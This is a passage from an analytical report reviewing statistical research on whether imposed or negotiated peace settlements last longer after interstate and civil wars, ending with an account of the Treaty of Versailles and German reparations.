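As an invented example, suppose peace has a 6 percent chance of ending each year after an ordinary war and a 2 percent chance after regime change. After ten years, peace still holds in 54 percent of the ordinary cases and 82 percent of the regime-change cases. If the yearly risk then rises to 6 percent for puppet regimes but stays at 2 percent for democracies, peace still holds twenty years after the war in 29 percent of the ordinary cases, 44 percent of the puppet cases and 67 percent of the democratic cases.

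The disagreement with Fortna over whether strong agreements make peace last is hard to resolve. A victor that has replaced the enemy's government has little use for a demilitarized zone or a joint commission, so a long peace can follow a weak agreement. Including such cases would weaken any link between strong agreements and lasting peace, even if strong agreements do help when both governments survive the war. Or the link may never have been robust and disappeared when the researchers looked at more wars and more influences.

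Reiter wrote in a 2011 article for E-International Relations, a website for scholars and students, that imposing a new government keeps the peace after a war more reliably than sending peacekeepers. His examples were Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945, and he added that Afghanistan and Iraq, whatever their other troubles, would not attack anyone. The Afghan government that the United States had installed fell when the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, but the United States and Afghanistan did not return to war, so the case would count as a success in a study of peace duration.

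Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, came to the opposite conclusion about relations between the intervener and its target. They looked beyond wars to pairs of states from 1816 to 2000, including those in which the intervener had acted covertly. Their list has 95 successful overt regime changes and 57 covert attempts, 25 of which succeeded. They asked whether the two states had a militarized dispute in the next five or ten years.

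Regime changes that replaced only the leader led to more disputes. Those that also replaced the institutions made no clear difference, whether or not the new institutions were democratic, and those that restored a deposed leader led to fewer disputes. Covert regime changes led to more disputes. Downes and O'Rourke attribute the bad results to the new ruler's position. The ruler's country has the same neighbours and powerful factions as before, and the ruler may lose office by serving a foreign patron too openly. In 1997 Rwanda helped install Laurent-Désiré Kabila as president of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and by 1998 the two governments were at war.

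Hashimoto (2017), in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, reviewed this work, though he had a stake in the argument as a co-author of the 2008 study. He notes that many findings are fragile and that where regime change appears to cause more conflict, the effect is small, at 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year. He concludes that regime change may have virtually no effect either way. But over ten years, two points a year would add up to about an 18 percent chance of a dispute that would not otherwise have happened.

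Hashimoto's complaints about the method are stronger. The data leave out failed overt attempts, which Downes and O'Rourke did not list because they presumed there were a great many. They also leave out pairs of states that neither share a border nor include a major power, which removes hundreds of thousands of observations. The study assumes that any effect ends within ten years, so it could miss a long peace like Germany's or Japan's. But Hashimoto accepts that regime change does harm that peace between states does not capture, and he cites research showing that it greatly raises the risk of civil war in the target country.

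### Why disputes and wars give different answers

Hashimoto's review also explains why two careful studies of regime change can disagree. States that overthrow each other's governments are unusually hostile to begin with, so they will tend to have more conflict afterwards than other pairs of states, most of which are at peace in any given year. Pairs that have just fought a war are closer to the same level of hostility, and regime change may look much better when the study compares it with those pairs. But that comparison answers the narrower question of what a victor should do once it has won. For a government deciding whether to overthrow a rival it is not at war with, the comparison with all pairs is more relevant, if the controls can account for the prior hostility.

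The Correlates of War data count even threats as disputes, so a settlement that counts as imposed may amount to one state making another release a captured ship. Wars have larger stakes, kill more people and leave more grievances, and by definition they are cases in which early bargaining failed. According to the summary of *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?* on Grantome, a database of research awards, studies of agreements after wars may miss the many agreements that stopped a dispute from becoming a war. A sample of wars can therefore make negotiation look worse than it is.

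A study of disputes has its own bias against negotiation if negotiated agreements tend to leave the contested issue unresolved. The states then quarrel over it again, perhaps without coming near a war, and the study counts the peace as broken. A study that tracks only new wars would count the same agreement as a success.

The period a study covers also matters. Wars since 1945 have involved far more negotiations than earlier ones, and third parties have often brought the sides together. Fazal argues that states have also largely stopped signing formal peace treaties. A sample that starts in 1816 therefore contains many treaties that a victor wrote after clearly winning, while a sample of ceasefires since the Second World War consists largely of truces that outsiders helped arrange. If imposed settlements last longer than negotiated ones in the sample from 1816, part of the reason may be that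 they were easier to enforce in the nineteenth century.

Germany and Japan, Reiter's leading examples of regime change securing peace, are missing from the data on trade after imposed settlements. So although both research programmes find that winners benefit from imposing their will, their evidence comes partly from different countries.

Wars between states are also rare, and few end in regime change, so a handful of cases can decide the result. Suppose peace held after all five wars that ended in regime change, while 40 percent of other ceasefires eventually failed. If regime change made no difference, all five would still hold about 8 percent of the time. If one of the five had failed, a record at least that good would occur by chance about 34 percent of the time, and it would be weak evidence that regime change mattered. Counting pairs of states does not help much, since every ally that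 fought Germany adds a pair but the same occupation kept the peace for all of them. Results from Quackenbush and Venteicher's 2,973 disputes depend much less on any one case, but most of those disputes were far too small to show what a great power does after a crushing defeat.

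## Statistical studies of peace after civil wars

Mason (2007), in *Sustaining the Peace after Civil War*, a review of the research for the US Army, counts four civil wars for every war between states since 1945, which gives researchers far more cases to study. About half of the countries that have had a civil war have had at least two. Researchers have therefore examined in several studies whether peace lasts longer when one side wins a civil war or when the two sides compromise.

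### The case for victory

The best-known argument for victory is *Give War a Chance* (Luttwak 1999), in which the American strategist Edward Luttwak claimed that a war leads to peace if it continues until one side wins decisively or both are exhausted. A ceasefire that outsiders arrange before then, he argued, lets both armies rest and rearm, which prolongs the war. He thought the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49 might have ended within weeks if the UN Security Council had not called two ceasefires.

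Luttwak was equally critical of the Dayton accords, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, because they left the country divided into three armed camps with little reason to negotiate a real settlement. Luttwak (2022) still described Bosnia as a frozen war. But fighting has not resumed in more than thirty years, so a study of peace duration would count Dayton as a success.

Luttwak has also conceded that the wars in Sudan and Angola went on for decades without bringing peace any closer. He explained that war leads to peace only by using up what people need to keep fighting. This makes the theory hard to test, because one can say that any ongoing war has not yet used up enough.

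Robert Harrison Wagner's chapter *The Causes of Peace* (1993) gives a more specific reason to expect victories to last. When former enemies share power in a new government, each can still restart the war, whereas a victory destroys the loser's organization. In the bargaining model, this keeps the loser's chance of winning a new war low.

Licklider (1995), in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*, tested Wagner's idea on 91 civil wars and found that victories were less likely than settlements to break down, but only in wars over identity, such as those between ethnic or religious groups. In those wars, genocide was also more likely after a victory than after a settlement. Some long periods of peace may therefore have lasted because the winner killed or drove out the people who might have fought again. Most measures of peace duration would not detect this, because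 a massacre of people who cannot fight back does not count as a civil war.

### How often wars resumed

Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, compiled data on 137 civil wars between 1940 and 2007, each averaging at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. She separated government victories from rebel victories. She also separated negotiated settlements, in which the sides agree on how to govern the country, from ceasefires and stalemates, in which they only stop fighting.

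| How the war ended | Wars | War resumed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| All victories | 81 | 10 | 12% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

These percentages are based on very few wars. If one of the five failed settlements had held, settlements would have failed as often as government victories. If the type of ending made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as wide as the one between victories and settlements about 21 percent of the time. For the gap between rebel and government victories, the figure is about 14 percent.

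The effects are larger and more reliable in Toft's statistical model, which controls for whether the war was about identity or territory, how many people died and how quickly they died. In this model, negotiated settlements raised the chance of another war by 27 percentage points compared with all other endings, and victories lowered it by 24. Rebel victories seem to account for most of the reduction, since government victories had no significant effect.

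The raw gap between settlements and all other endings is only about 7 points, so most of the 27-point difference comes from the adjustments. The model predicts that wars with many deaths spread over a long time are less likely to resume. Settlements tend to end long wars, so the model probably predicted that they would hold better than they did. If it overestimates how much a long war reduces the risk of another, it also overestimates how badly settlements perform.

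The finding also weakened when Toft added income per person to the model. Victory in general still had a significant effect, but negotiated settlements and rebel victories no longer did. Toft attributes this to missing income figures for more than half of the wars. She may be right, since a real effect is harder to detect in a small sample, but the result for rebel victories remains uncertain until someone tests it with better income data.

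### Why rebel victories might last

Toft's explanation is that peace lasts when former enemies benefit from keeping it and expect harm if they break it. She had already proposed this in a working paper, *Peace through Security*. Negotiated settlements are good at providing benefits, such as elections, a role in government and money for soldiers who return to civilian life. But they usually neglect reform of the army and police, and the foreign governments that helped arrange them are rarely willing to use force against a side that breaks the agreement.

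A government that wins a civil war still has an army that can punish new rebels, but it has little reason to offer the losers anything. Victorious rebels also have an army, but they have more reason to share the benefits of peace because they need support at home and recognition from foreign governments that dislike seeing other governments overthrown.

Her main example is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Army took power in 1986. The new government gave senior posts to leaders of other parties, took soldiers from the defeated armies into its own, and set up village councils that included every adult. By 1986, income per person had fallen to 58 percent of its level at independence, and by 1997 it had recovered to 80 percent. But the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in the north, fought the new government for about two decades, so Uganda is an awkward example of lasting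 peace.

Another difficulty is a possible selection effect, which Toft acknowledges. Rebels have to be unusually well organized and popular to defeat a government, and the same strengths would help them keep the peace afterwards, whatever they offered the losers.

She favors settlements that include a credible threat, and does not conclude that outsiders should let civil wars run until someone wins. Her model is El Salvador, where a war largely about land and class ended in an agreement that dealt mostly with rebuilding the security forces.

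### Guarantees and power-sharing

Walter has a different explanation for why so few negotiated settlements last. She argues that the two sides can often agree on terms but cannot trust each other to keep them while they disarm, so they need an outside power to protect them during that period.

Barbara Walter found serious negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. An outside power guaranteed the agreement in six of these, and all six settlements lasted at least five years. Only two of the 11 without a guarantee lasted that long, Colombia's in 1958 and Yemen's in 1970. In both countries, neither side had to disband a large partisan army, so neither had much to fear from a surprise attack.

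The guarantees ranged from the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie's promise to protect Sudanese rebels to the deployment of 14,000 American soldiers in Lebanon. Weak guarantees were enough when the agreement gave each side a large share of political and military power. Sudan's rebels, for example, got a regional government and half of the army's southern command. Walter later claimed slightly less in *Committing to Peace*, writing that negotiations with a third party to help carry out the agreement "almost always" succeeded. *Rethinking models of civil war settlement* also found that guarantors made settlements more stable.

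Some of these settlements were hardly negotiated. Syria sent 30,000 soldiers to Lebanon in 1976, and Walter admits that intervention on this scale makes it hard to distinguish a negotiated settlement from one that outsiders impose.

Walter's five-year test also makes settlements look more durable than they were. She counts Sudan's 1972 agreement and Lebanon's settlement as successes, but Toft includes both among her five failures, and war returned to Sudan in 1983. Walter's results are therefore better evidence of how settlements survive their most dangerous years than of what makes them last for decades.

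Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie emphasize the terms of the agreement. According to Toft's summary of their study of 16 peace agreements signed between 1980 and 1996, peace had the best prospects where the former enemies fully carried out plans to share control of the armed forces. Hartzell and Hoddie's later book, *Crafting Peace* (2007), extends the argument to political, economic and territorial power. A side with a secure share of the institutions that could be used against it has less to fear from disarming.

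Cause is hard to tell from effect here, because an agreement takes years to carry out, and one that collapses early can never be fully carried out, whatever caused the collapse. Wagner's objection also still applies, because a side that commands half of the army can use it to start another war. In Rwanda, a 1993 agreement to share power and merge the two armies was followed within a year by genocide and then by a rebel victory.

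### Low-level conflicts and newer data

Joakim Kreutz of Uppsala University challenged the case for victory in a 2015 briefing paper for IDOS, a German development research institute. He studied 357 occasions between 1946 and 2012 when fighting between a government and rebels stopped. Most commonly, in 41 percent of cases, it stopped without a victory, peace agreement or ceasefire. Talks failed, the rebels turned on each other or the violence fell below 25 deaths a year, the minimum for inclusion in the data. Only 31 percent of these cases then stayed peaceful for ten years, compared with 61 percent after victories, 48 percent after peace agreements and 47 percent after ceasefires.

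Peace still holds better after victories than after agreements, but Kreutz thinks the comparison is unfair because victories usually end short conflicts, including failed coups. Fighting had lasted about six months on average before a victory and almost five years before a peace agreement. Only nine victories came after five or more years of fighting. Victory may therefore not be a realistic alternative to an agreement for a government in a long war. Kreutz's figures do not show whether victories or agreements last longer after equally long wars. His objection is weaker against Toft's results, because her threshold of 1,000 deaths a year excludes many of the small conflicts that concern him.

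His data suggest that the treatment of the losers matters more than whether the war ended in victory. When former rebels joined the government, peace lasted at least five years in 22 of 30 cases after a victory and in 18 of 24 after an agreement, about three-quarters either way. Peace was most durable when the rebels had demobilized, though even then about one conflict in five resumed within ten years. However, winners may share power mainly with the losers they already trust.

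The two datasets also define a broken peace differently. Fighting resumed within ten years after 39 percent of the victories in Kreutz's data, whereas war resumed after only 12 percent of those in Toft's, over a much longer period. In Colombia, for example, the largest rebel group, the FARC, signed a peace agreement in 2016 and disarmed, but breakaway factions are still fighting. By Toft's standard the peace has probably held, but under a threshold of 25 deaths a year, the fighting would probably count as a new conflict.

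The advantage of rebel victories has not held up well in this broader data. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, Kreutz found that conflicts were less likely to recur after government victories, contrary to Toft's emphasis. The disagreement may come from the many small conflicts he included, in which governments usually defeat the rebels quickly.

Toft's comparison also partly reflects when the wars ended. Victories ended at least three-quarters of civil wars in every decade up to the 1980s, but only 41 percent in the 1990s, and two-thirds of the negotiated settlements date from that decade. Howard and Stark, in *How Civil Wars End*, link how civil wars end to the international system and to the norms outside powers follow. Peace after a 1990s settlement may therefore have been fragile for reasons unrelated to the terms, such as the collapse of the foreign aid that had kept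 weak governments in place.

Recent rebel victories have had mixed results. Libyan rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 with the help of NATO air power, and the country was at war again by 2014. Adding this case to Toft's table would raise the failure rate for rebel victories from 6 to 9 percent. The Taliban won in Afghanistan in 2021 and have shared almost no power with their former opponents, yet full-scale civil war has not returned. If that lasts, it will suggest that the threat of harm can keep the peace without the benefits. Syrian rebels took Damascus in December 2024, and it is too early to say whether peace will last there.

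### What applies to states

Negotiated settlements should do better between states than these figures suggest. A state that signs a peace treaty keeps its army and its borders. It can fortify the border or look for allies during the peace, and it can resume fighting at about its previous strength if the other side breaks the treaty. The parties to a civil war usually have to merge into one country with one army. Once they have disarmed, they can neither enforce the agreement nor survive a betrayal, so their commitment problem is much worse.

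Victory should have less of an advantage in wars between states, because Wagner's argument depends on destroying the loser's organization. A defeated state usually still has a government that can collect taxes and rebuild an army. Occupation or foreign-imposed regime change comes closest to a victory in a civil war. A treaty that disarms the loser also leaves it somewhat like rebels who have handed in their weapons, though Walter notes that force reductions in international treaties do not leave states defenceless.

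Toft's point about harm and benefit is easier to apply to states than the idea of outside guarantees. In the bargaining model, benefits raise the loser's share, and the threat of harm makes a new war worse for it. Walter argues that a guarantor must be at least as strong as the side it may have to punish, as Ethiopia was in relation to Sudan. If one country had a very large lead in AI, no other state would be strong enough to guarantee that country's promises to weaker rivals.

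## Whether the statistics show that imposing terms causes longer peace

Most studies of disputes between states find that peace lasts longer after imposed settlements than after negotiated ones. But a winner choosing between the two needs to know how long peace would last under each after the same conflict. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers compare different conflicts, and those in which one side dictated terms differ in many ways from those in which both sides bargained.

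### How terms with no effect can look effective

Suppose there have been 200 wars. In 100 of them one side was far stronger, and in the other 100 the sides were about even. Whatever the terms, peace holds for twenty years after 80 percent of the lopsided wars, because a badly beaten loser is too weak to fight again, and after 50 percent of the even ones. Winners can dictate terms more easily when they are far ahead, so they impose them in 80 of the lopsided wars and only 20 of the even ones.

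| Wars | Peace held after imposed terms | Peace held after negotiated terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Even | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

Imposing terms had no effect on whether peace lasted, but a researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it made peace 18 percentage points more likely to last. Lopsided wars account for 80 percent of the imposed settlements and 20 percent of the negotiated ones, and peace is 30 points more likely to last after a lopsided war. Multiplying the 60-point difference in the share of lopsided wars by those 30 points gives the 18 points.

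The same pattern can hide harm. If dictated terms anger losers enough to lower the chance of peace by 10 percentage points in every war, imposed peaces still hold 64 percent of the time. Because that is higher than 56 percent, the researcher would recommend terms that make war more likely.

Statisticians call the type of settlement endogenous in such cases because the factors that determine how long peace lasts also influence which type the sides get.

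The bias can also make imposed settlements look worse than they are, because victors may save their harshest terms for the losers they fear most. The Allies occupied Germany in 1945 partly because it had gone to war again twenty-one years after its previous defeat, and a victor that expects no more trouble from a loser may not bother to occupy it. Both biases probably exist. But a state has to be strong before it can dictate terms, so the bias from strength is probably larger in a long list of mostly minor disputes, and the bias from fear of the loser is probably larger among the few total defeats.

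### Controlling for strength

The usual remedy is to compare only conflicts in which the two sides were equally mismatched. This works in the invented example because the gap disappears within each row. For real conflicts, researchers have to measure the mismatch, and most use a capability index that averages a state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, iron and steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. By this index China overtook the United States in the 1990s, though few generals at the time would have considered China the stronger power.

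Studies disagree about how well measures of power predict the outcomes of conflicts. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) found that relative military capability predicted victory in wars between states more strongly and consistently than wealth or democracy did. *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, a web summary of research that used machine learning, reports that the standard capability ratio predicts the outcomes of conflicts no better than random guesses. Both findings can be right, because the best of three predictors may still be a poor one.

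Governments also misjudge relative strength. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started the 79 large wars between 1815 and 1991 won 55 percent of them, and only a third of those after 1945. They also report that relative power often predicts outcomes badly. If governments with so much at stake guess wrong this often, an index based on steel production and troop numbers is unlikely to distinguish lopsided wars from even ones reliably.

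A poor measure of capabilities leaves most of the selection effect in place. If an index puts each of the 200 invented wars in the right row three times out of four, imposed peaces still look about 15 points more durable within each row. With an index that is right nine times out of ten, the false gap is still 8 points. A study that controls for capabilities may therefore remove only a small part of the problem. The machine-learning research also produced a better score from the same data, which researchers could easily use to recheck the older findings.

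Controls can also hide a treaty's effect. If a treaty keeps the peace by disarming the loser, controlling for the balance of power in each later year removes that effect, because it compares the disarmed loser with losers that were weak anyway. The balance of power just before signing would be a better control, but the index has only one value per year.

### When outsiders decide which wars end in talks

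Outside governments also influence which wars end in a negotiated settlement. *Words of War* (Min 2025) records whether the two sides were negotiating on each day of the wars between states from 1823 to 2003. They were negotiating on 11 percent of war-days before 1945 and 28 percent afterwards. Outsiders prompted 27 of the 116 rounds of talks before 1945 (23 percent) and 49 of the 73 since (67 percent).

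Min argues that a government left to itself hesitates to propose talks because the offer may look like weakness. Before 1945, talks were therefore more likely to start once recent battles had clearly favoured one side. For wars after 1945, he found no reliable link between recent battles and the start of talks, although talks were still much more likely to end a war if one side was winning.

He compares two wars involving Greeks and Turks. In 1897 the two governments did not negotiate until the Turkish army had shown its superiority. In Cyprus in 1974, outside pressure produced constant talks, which mostly failed until Turkey had made large territorial gains.

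The label "negotiated" therefore covers different things in different periods. Before 1945 it mostly describes settlements that followed a clear trend on the battlefield. After 1945 it often describes agreements that outsiders pressed on two sides who could still expect to do better by fighting. In the invented example, outside pressure moves evenly matched wars into the negotiated column. If peace then breaks down, the cause may be the early ceasefire, as Werner and Yuen argued, rather than the bargaining.

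Some governments negotiate only to gain time. In October 2022 Ukraine refused Russia's call for a ceasefire and talks because it suspected that Russia wanted to rest and rearm, and Min writes that Russian sources later confirmed this suspicion. A study that counted such a ceasefire as a negotiated settlement would record a failed settlement, even though one side never intended to keep it.

Min tested whether outsiders simply step into the wars that are hardest to settle, using 151 diplomatic interventions in wars after 1945. Half of the interventions came in the first third of the war, and neither the stakes nor the number of states fighting made outsiders significantly more likely to step in. Outsiders intervened in wars among smaller states at about seven times the rate they did in wars involving a major power. He concludes that outsiders do not systematically choose the hardest cases.

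His evidence is useful but not conclusive. Some wars look hard to end from the first week, so an early intervention does not show that the case was easy. He also tests only whether wars end, and a war that ends easily can still restart. His figures do suggest that studies of small states' ceasefires are a poor guide to what great powers can expect, since outsiders can rarely push a great power into talks.

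### Terms that reflect the peace the sides expect

The sides also choose how strong to make an agreement, and their expectations about the coming peace affect that choice. This could exaggerate the benefit that Fortna found in strong agreements, as the sceptics she answered argue. It could also hide some of that benefit if the states most afraid of another war insist on the most protection.

The strength of an agreement is hard to measure, because counting clauses gives a complaints office the same weight as a demilitarized zone. Crescenzi and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, in which a question that only the best students answer correctly reveals more than one that everybody gets right. They used it to estimate the overall strength of civil war agreements from the clauses in each one. This measures strength better, but researchers still cannot tell from it why some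 parties accepted strong terms.

The University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure* claims that UN leadership and provisions for including women after the war together make civil wars 37 percent less likely to recur, and matter more than geopolitical, demographic and other background factors. *How to prevent civil war recurrence* (2026), a notice for a session at the British International Studies Association's conference, reports an 11 percent reduction for the provisions on women alone. Some of the reduction may be a real effect of broader support for the peace. But governments and rebels that accept such terms may also have been ready to stop fighting anyway, and a study can only compare the provisions with the background factors it has measured.

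Peacekeeping offers the clearest evidence that parties shape terms to fit their expectations. Yuen's *Negotiating Peacekeeping Consent* covers 172 ceasefires in civil wars since 1947. In many of them, the parties agreed to a mission but restricted its tasks, where it could go, or the number and origin of its troops. A side that plans to attack has an obvious reason to do this, but so does a side that wants peace and expects to be cheated. Before the genocide in Rwanda, for example, the rebels distrusted the UN and sought limits on its mission.

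Yuen estimated that when a treaty accompanied the ceasefire but no peacekeepers arrived, fighting resumed within two years in 92 percent of cases where the parties had given restricted consent to a mission, and in 9 percent of cases where they had not agreed to any mission. With peacekeepers, the estimate for restricted consent fell from 92 percent to 67 percent. These estimates are extreme and come from few cases, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. They still show that a simple comparison of cases with and without peacekeepers could be misleading, because the parties who most expected trouble had often agreed to a mission.

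Yuen used an instrument to separate the effect of consent from the expectations behind it. An instrument is a variable that changes the terms but affects the peace only through them. Hers was the distance between the political positions of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who can more easily approve a mission when their positions are close, whatever the fighters intend. But divided great powers may also arm opposite sides, which would affect the peace directly. Yuen included measures of great-power involvement to reduce that risk.

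Fortna corrects only for the difficulties she could measure. An instrumental variable can also correct for unmeasured ones, provided that it affects the outcome only through the treatment.

### Matching and other remedies

No comparable instrument for imposed settlements is in common use. Such an instrument would have to make winners more likely to dictate terms without affecting the peace in any other way. The sudden death of a leader comes close, but it can also change how friendly the two states are. When Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in 1762, her armies held East Prussia. Her successor, Peter III, gave it back and made peace, but he admired the Prussian king and would probably have been friendlier whatever the terms.

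Research on trade has a better way to separate cause from effect. Trade may prevent conflict, but fear of conflict also discourages trade. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* addresses this problem by using the improvement of air transport relative to shipping, which increased trade between some countries more than others for reasons unrelated to their conflicts. With data from 1962 to 2014, it finds that trade reduces the probability and intensity of conflict.

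Other researchers have dealt with trade by estimating an equation for trade together with one for conflict. This does not solve the problem of imposed settlements, because the equations take the type of settlement as given. An equation for the type of settlement would need something like Yuen's instrument. Quackenbush and Venteicher analysed what leads to each type of settlement, but they called the analysis preliminary.

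Matching pairs each imposed settlement with a negotiated one that followed a similar conflict. Yuen rejected the usual form because it assumes the researcher knows everything that determined who got which terms. She tried another form as a check but had too few cases. In the invented example, only 20 of the lopsided wars ended in negotiated settlements and only 20 of the even wars ended in imposed ones, so matching leaves 40 pairs out of 200 wars. Total defeats can hardly be matched at all, because almost no victor that had occupied its enemy's capital then bargained with it as an equal.

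Most of the findings that favour imposed settlements come from hazard analysis of how long peace lasts. According to Yuen, statisticians have no agreed method for dealing with endogenous factors in this kind of analysis. She instead asked the simpler question of whether fighting had resumed within two or ten years.

### Missing losers and disputed winners

Survival analysis can handle cases that leave the data early only if they leave for reasons unrelated to the risk of breakdown. In a medical trial, for example, dropouts bias the result if patients leave because the treatment made them ill, but not if they leave because of a new job. Occupied losers leave the data on disputes between states because the victor controls them so completely. That control also affects the risk of breakdown, so the condition fails.

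Germany and Japan have not fought their conquerors since 1945, so omitting them makes imposed settlements look less durable than they have been. Omitting Korea makes them look more durable. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and violently suppressed mass protests there in 1919, but a list of disputes between states excludes revolts in a country that is no longer a state. The data are therefore least informative about the most extreme settlements.

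Researchers also disagree about who won. The revised data from Stam and colleagues split the world wars into smaller wars and record which states each participant fought and the result. This matters for a country like France, which lost to Germany in 1940 but was among the winners in 1945.

Random coding errors mostly make real differences look smaller. If coders misclassified 15% of the invented settlements at random, the gap would shrink from 18 points to 13. But coders usually know whether the peace lasted, and they may be readier to see a clear winner where it did. If they recorded ten of the lasting negotiated settlements as imposed, the gap would grow to 25 points.

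Several fields share these errors. According to the award summary on Grantome, studies of rivalry, territorial conflict and bargaining have all relied on the same two-way division between imposed and negotiated settlements. Ten studies that use the same set of codes are therefore much weaker confirmation than ten with separate data.

### Wars against somebody else

A study that follows pairs of states counts a peace as intact even if the loser attacks a third country. After its defeat in the Crimean War, Russia conquered much of Central Asia, taking Tashkent in 1865 and Samarkand in 1868. These conquests would not appear in a study of peace between Russia and Britain.

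*Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) tracked defeated states through all their later disputes. It found that losers whose government the victor had replaced, or whose state had ceased to exist for a time, were less likely to use force again than losers of more limited wars. When they did use force, they tended to use it against states other than the victor. Its author expects the drop to be temporary, because the loser eventually recovers the capacity to fight.

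An invented example shows how much this could distort a study of pairs. Suppose a loser would normally have a 4 percent chance each year of fighting the victor and a 4 percent chance of fighting somebody else, and imposed terms change these to 1 and 7 percent. The chance of twenty years' peace with the victor rises from 44 to 82 percent, but the chance that the loser avoids all war for those twenty years remains about 19 percent. That might satisfy a victor concerned only with its own safety, but it would not satisfy allies that border the loser.

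### What the figures can still support

In the studies, a new dispute between two states is less likely than usual if one dictated terms to the other after an earlier dispute. An analyst can use this pattern to make forecasts without knowing its cause. A winner cannot use it in the same way to choose terms, because adopting the terms that strong states usually impose does not make the winner any stronger.

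A larger gap also takes stronger selection to explain. In Joakim Kreutz's data on civil conflicts, peace was 13 percentage points more likely to last ten years after a victory than after a peace agreement. Suppose that 90 percent of the victories and 40 percent of the agreements ended short conflicts. Selection on length alone would then explain the whole gap if peace were 26 points more likely to last after short conflicts than after long ones. That difference is large, but believable if many of the short conflicts were failed coups. Toft's adjustments, by contrast, widened the gap in her data.

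The evidence for a clear military result depends less on how researchers decide whether terms were imposed, because Werner and Yuen's findings on ceasefires and Min's on talks both concern which side was winning the battles. These findings do not show whether the winner should then take everything it can.

A country with a very large lead in AI would be in the top row of the invented table, with the winners of lopsided wars. Its choice between bargaining and dictating depends on how the 20 that bargained fared compared with the 80 that dictated. Too few real winners of lopsided wars have chosen to bargain for a statistical comparison, so it is easier to compare the two kinds of settlement case by case.

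## The Treaty of Versailles and its revision, 1919 to 1939

The Allies made Germany sign the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, after the First World War, and twenty years later Germany was at war with Britain and France again. People who argue against dictating peace terms usually cite this treaty. But the settlement Hitler overthrew was no longer quite the one the Allies had dictated, because the two sides had since negotiated large changes to it.

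### How the Allies set the terms

Germany asked for peace in October 1918 on the basis of the Fourteen Points, US President Woodrow Wilson's programme for a moderate settlement. The armistice that followed left Germany unable to resume the war. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Paris Peace Conference and its Consequences*, the armistice's military conditions amounted to surrender, but German leaders believed that the notes exchanged beforehand guaranteed them a treaty based on Wilson's principles.

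The Allies negotiated the terms among themselves and handed them to a German delegation on 7 May 1919. The Germans could comment only in writing, and they won few changes. The most important was a vote in Upper Silesia, which the draft had given to Poland.

The Office of the Historian's *Section I.—General Provisions (Art. 231 to 244)*, part of the US State Department's annotated edition of the treaty, describes how Germany came to sign. The German cabinet resigned on 19 June. On 22 June the National Assembly voted 237 to 138 to sign, but without accepting responsibility for the war or agreeing to hand over people accused of war crimes. The Allies replied that Germany must accept the treaty as a whole or refuse it, and their armies were ready to advance if it refused. The next day the German government wrote that it was "yielding to superior force" and still considered the conditions unjust.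 It signed on 28 June.

The treaty took 13 percent of Germany's territory and 10 percent of its population, according to *The Demonization of Versailles* (Keylor 2013), a review of an article by the historian Sally Marks. Alsace-Lorraine went to France, and Poland gained a corridor to the sea. The treaty also barred Germany from uniting with Austria and limited its army to 100,000 volunteers, with no tanks or aircraft.

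Allied troops were to occupy the land west of the Rhine and leave it in three stages, after five, ten and fifteen years. Germany could never station troops or build fortifications there, or within 50 kilometres east of the river. France had wanted to detach the area from Germany, but accepted this compromise in return for American and British promises to defend France. The US Senate never considered the American promise, and the British one lapsed with it.

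Article 231 made Germany accept responsibility for the Allies' losses, and in Article 232 the Allies conceded that Germany could not pay for all of them. The Allies meant Article 231 as the legal basis for Article 232. The German version described Germany as the "author" of the losses, and Germans came to call Article 231 the war-guilt clause. Austria and Hungary signed nearly identical wording, and neither government read it as an admission of guilt.

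The German delegation's written comments give some idea of what a negotiated treaty might have contained. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, Germany was willing to end conscription, cut its army to 100,000 after a transition and accept a neutral zone in the west. In return it wanted immediate membership of the League of Nations as an equal, and an end to conscription in other states within two years. It also offered reparations of up to 100 billion gold marks. The two sides were therefore closer on some clauses than the later quarrel suggests, though a government unable to keep fighting may offer more than its successors would be willing to deliver.

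### What Germany owed and what the Allies expected

The treaty set no total for reparations because the Allies could not agree on one. In June 1920 their premiers tentatively decided to ask for 269 billion gold marks. In April 1921 the Reparation Commission, the Allied body in charge, set the total at 132 billion, or about 33 billion US dollars at the time. The payment schedule of May 1921 divided the debt into three classes of bonds.

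| Bonds | Gold marks | Yearly cost at 6 percent | When Germany had to start paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 billion | 0.72 billion | 1921 |
| B | 38 billion | 2.28 billion | 1921 |
| C | 82 billion | 4.92 billion | Only once the Commission judged that Germany's payments could cover them |

The A and B bonds totaled 50 billion, the amount Germany was realistically expected to pay, and would have taken about 37 years to redeem. If the Allies had waited that long to issue the C bonds, the 82 billion would have been worth only about 13.5 billion in 1921, at 5 percent interest. According to an article on the History News Network, Allied leaders never expected to receive the full 132 billion and chose the figure to satisfy their own voters.

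Eleven days before the Allies issued the schedule, Germany had offered to take on a capital debt of 50 billion. Germany had hoped the United States would mediate, but the United States judged that the Allies would not accept the proposal even as a basis for discussion. The Allies then gave Germany six days to accept the schedule and threatened to occupy the Ruhr, its main industrial region, if it refused, and Germany accepted.

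The C bonds still did some harm. Any improvement in Germany's finances could have led the Commission to issue them, so German governments had a reason to look poor. The bonds also let German politicians campaign against a debt of 132 billion that nobody was trying to collect in full.

### How the terms changed

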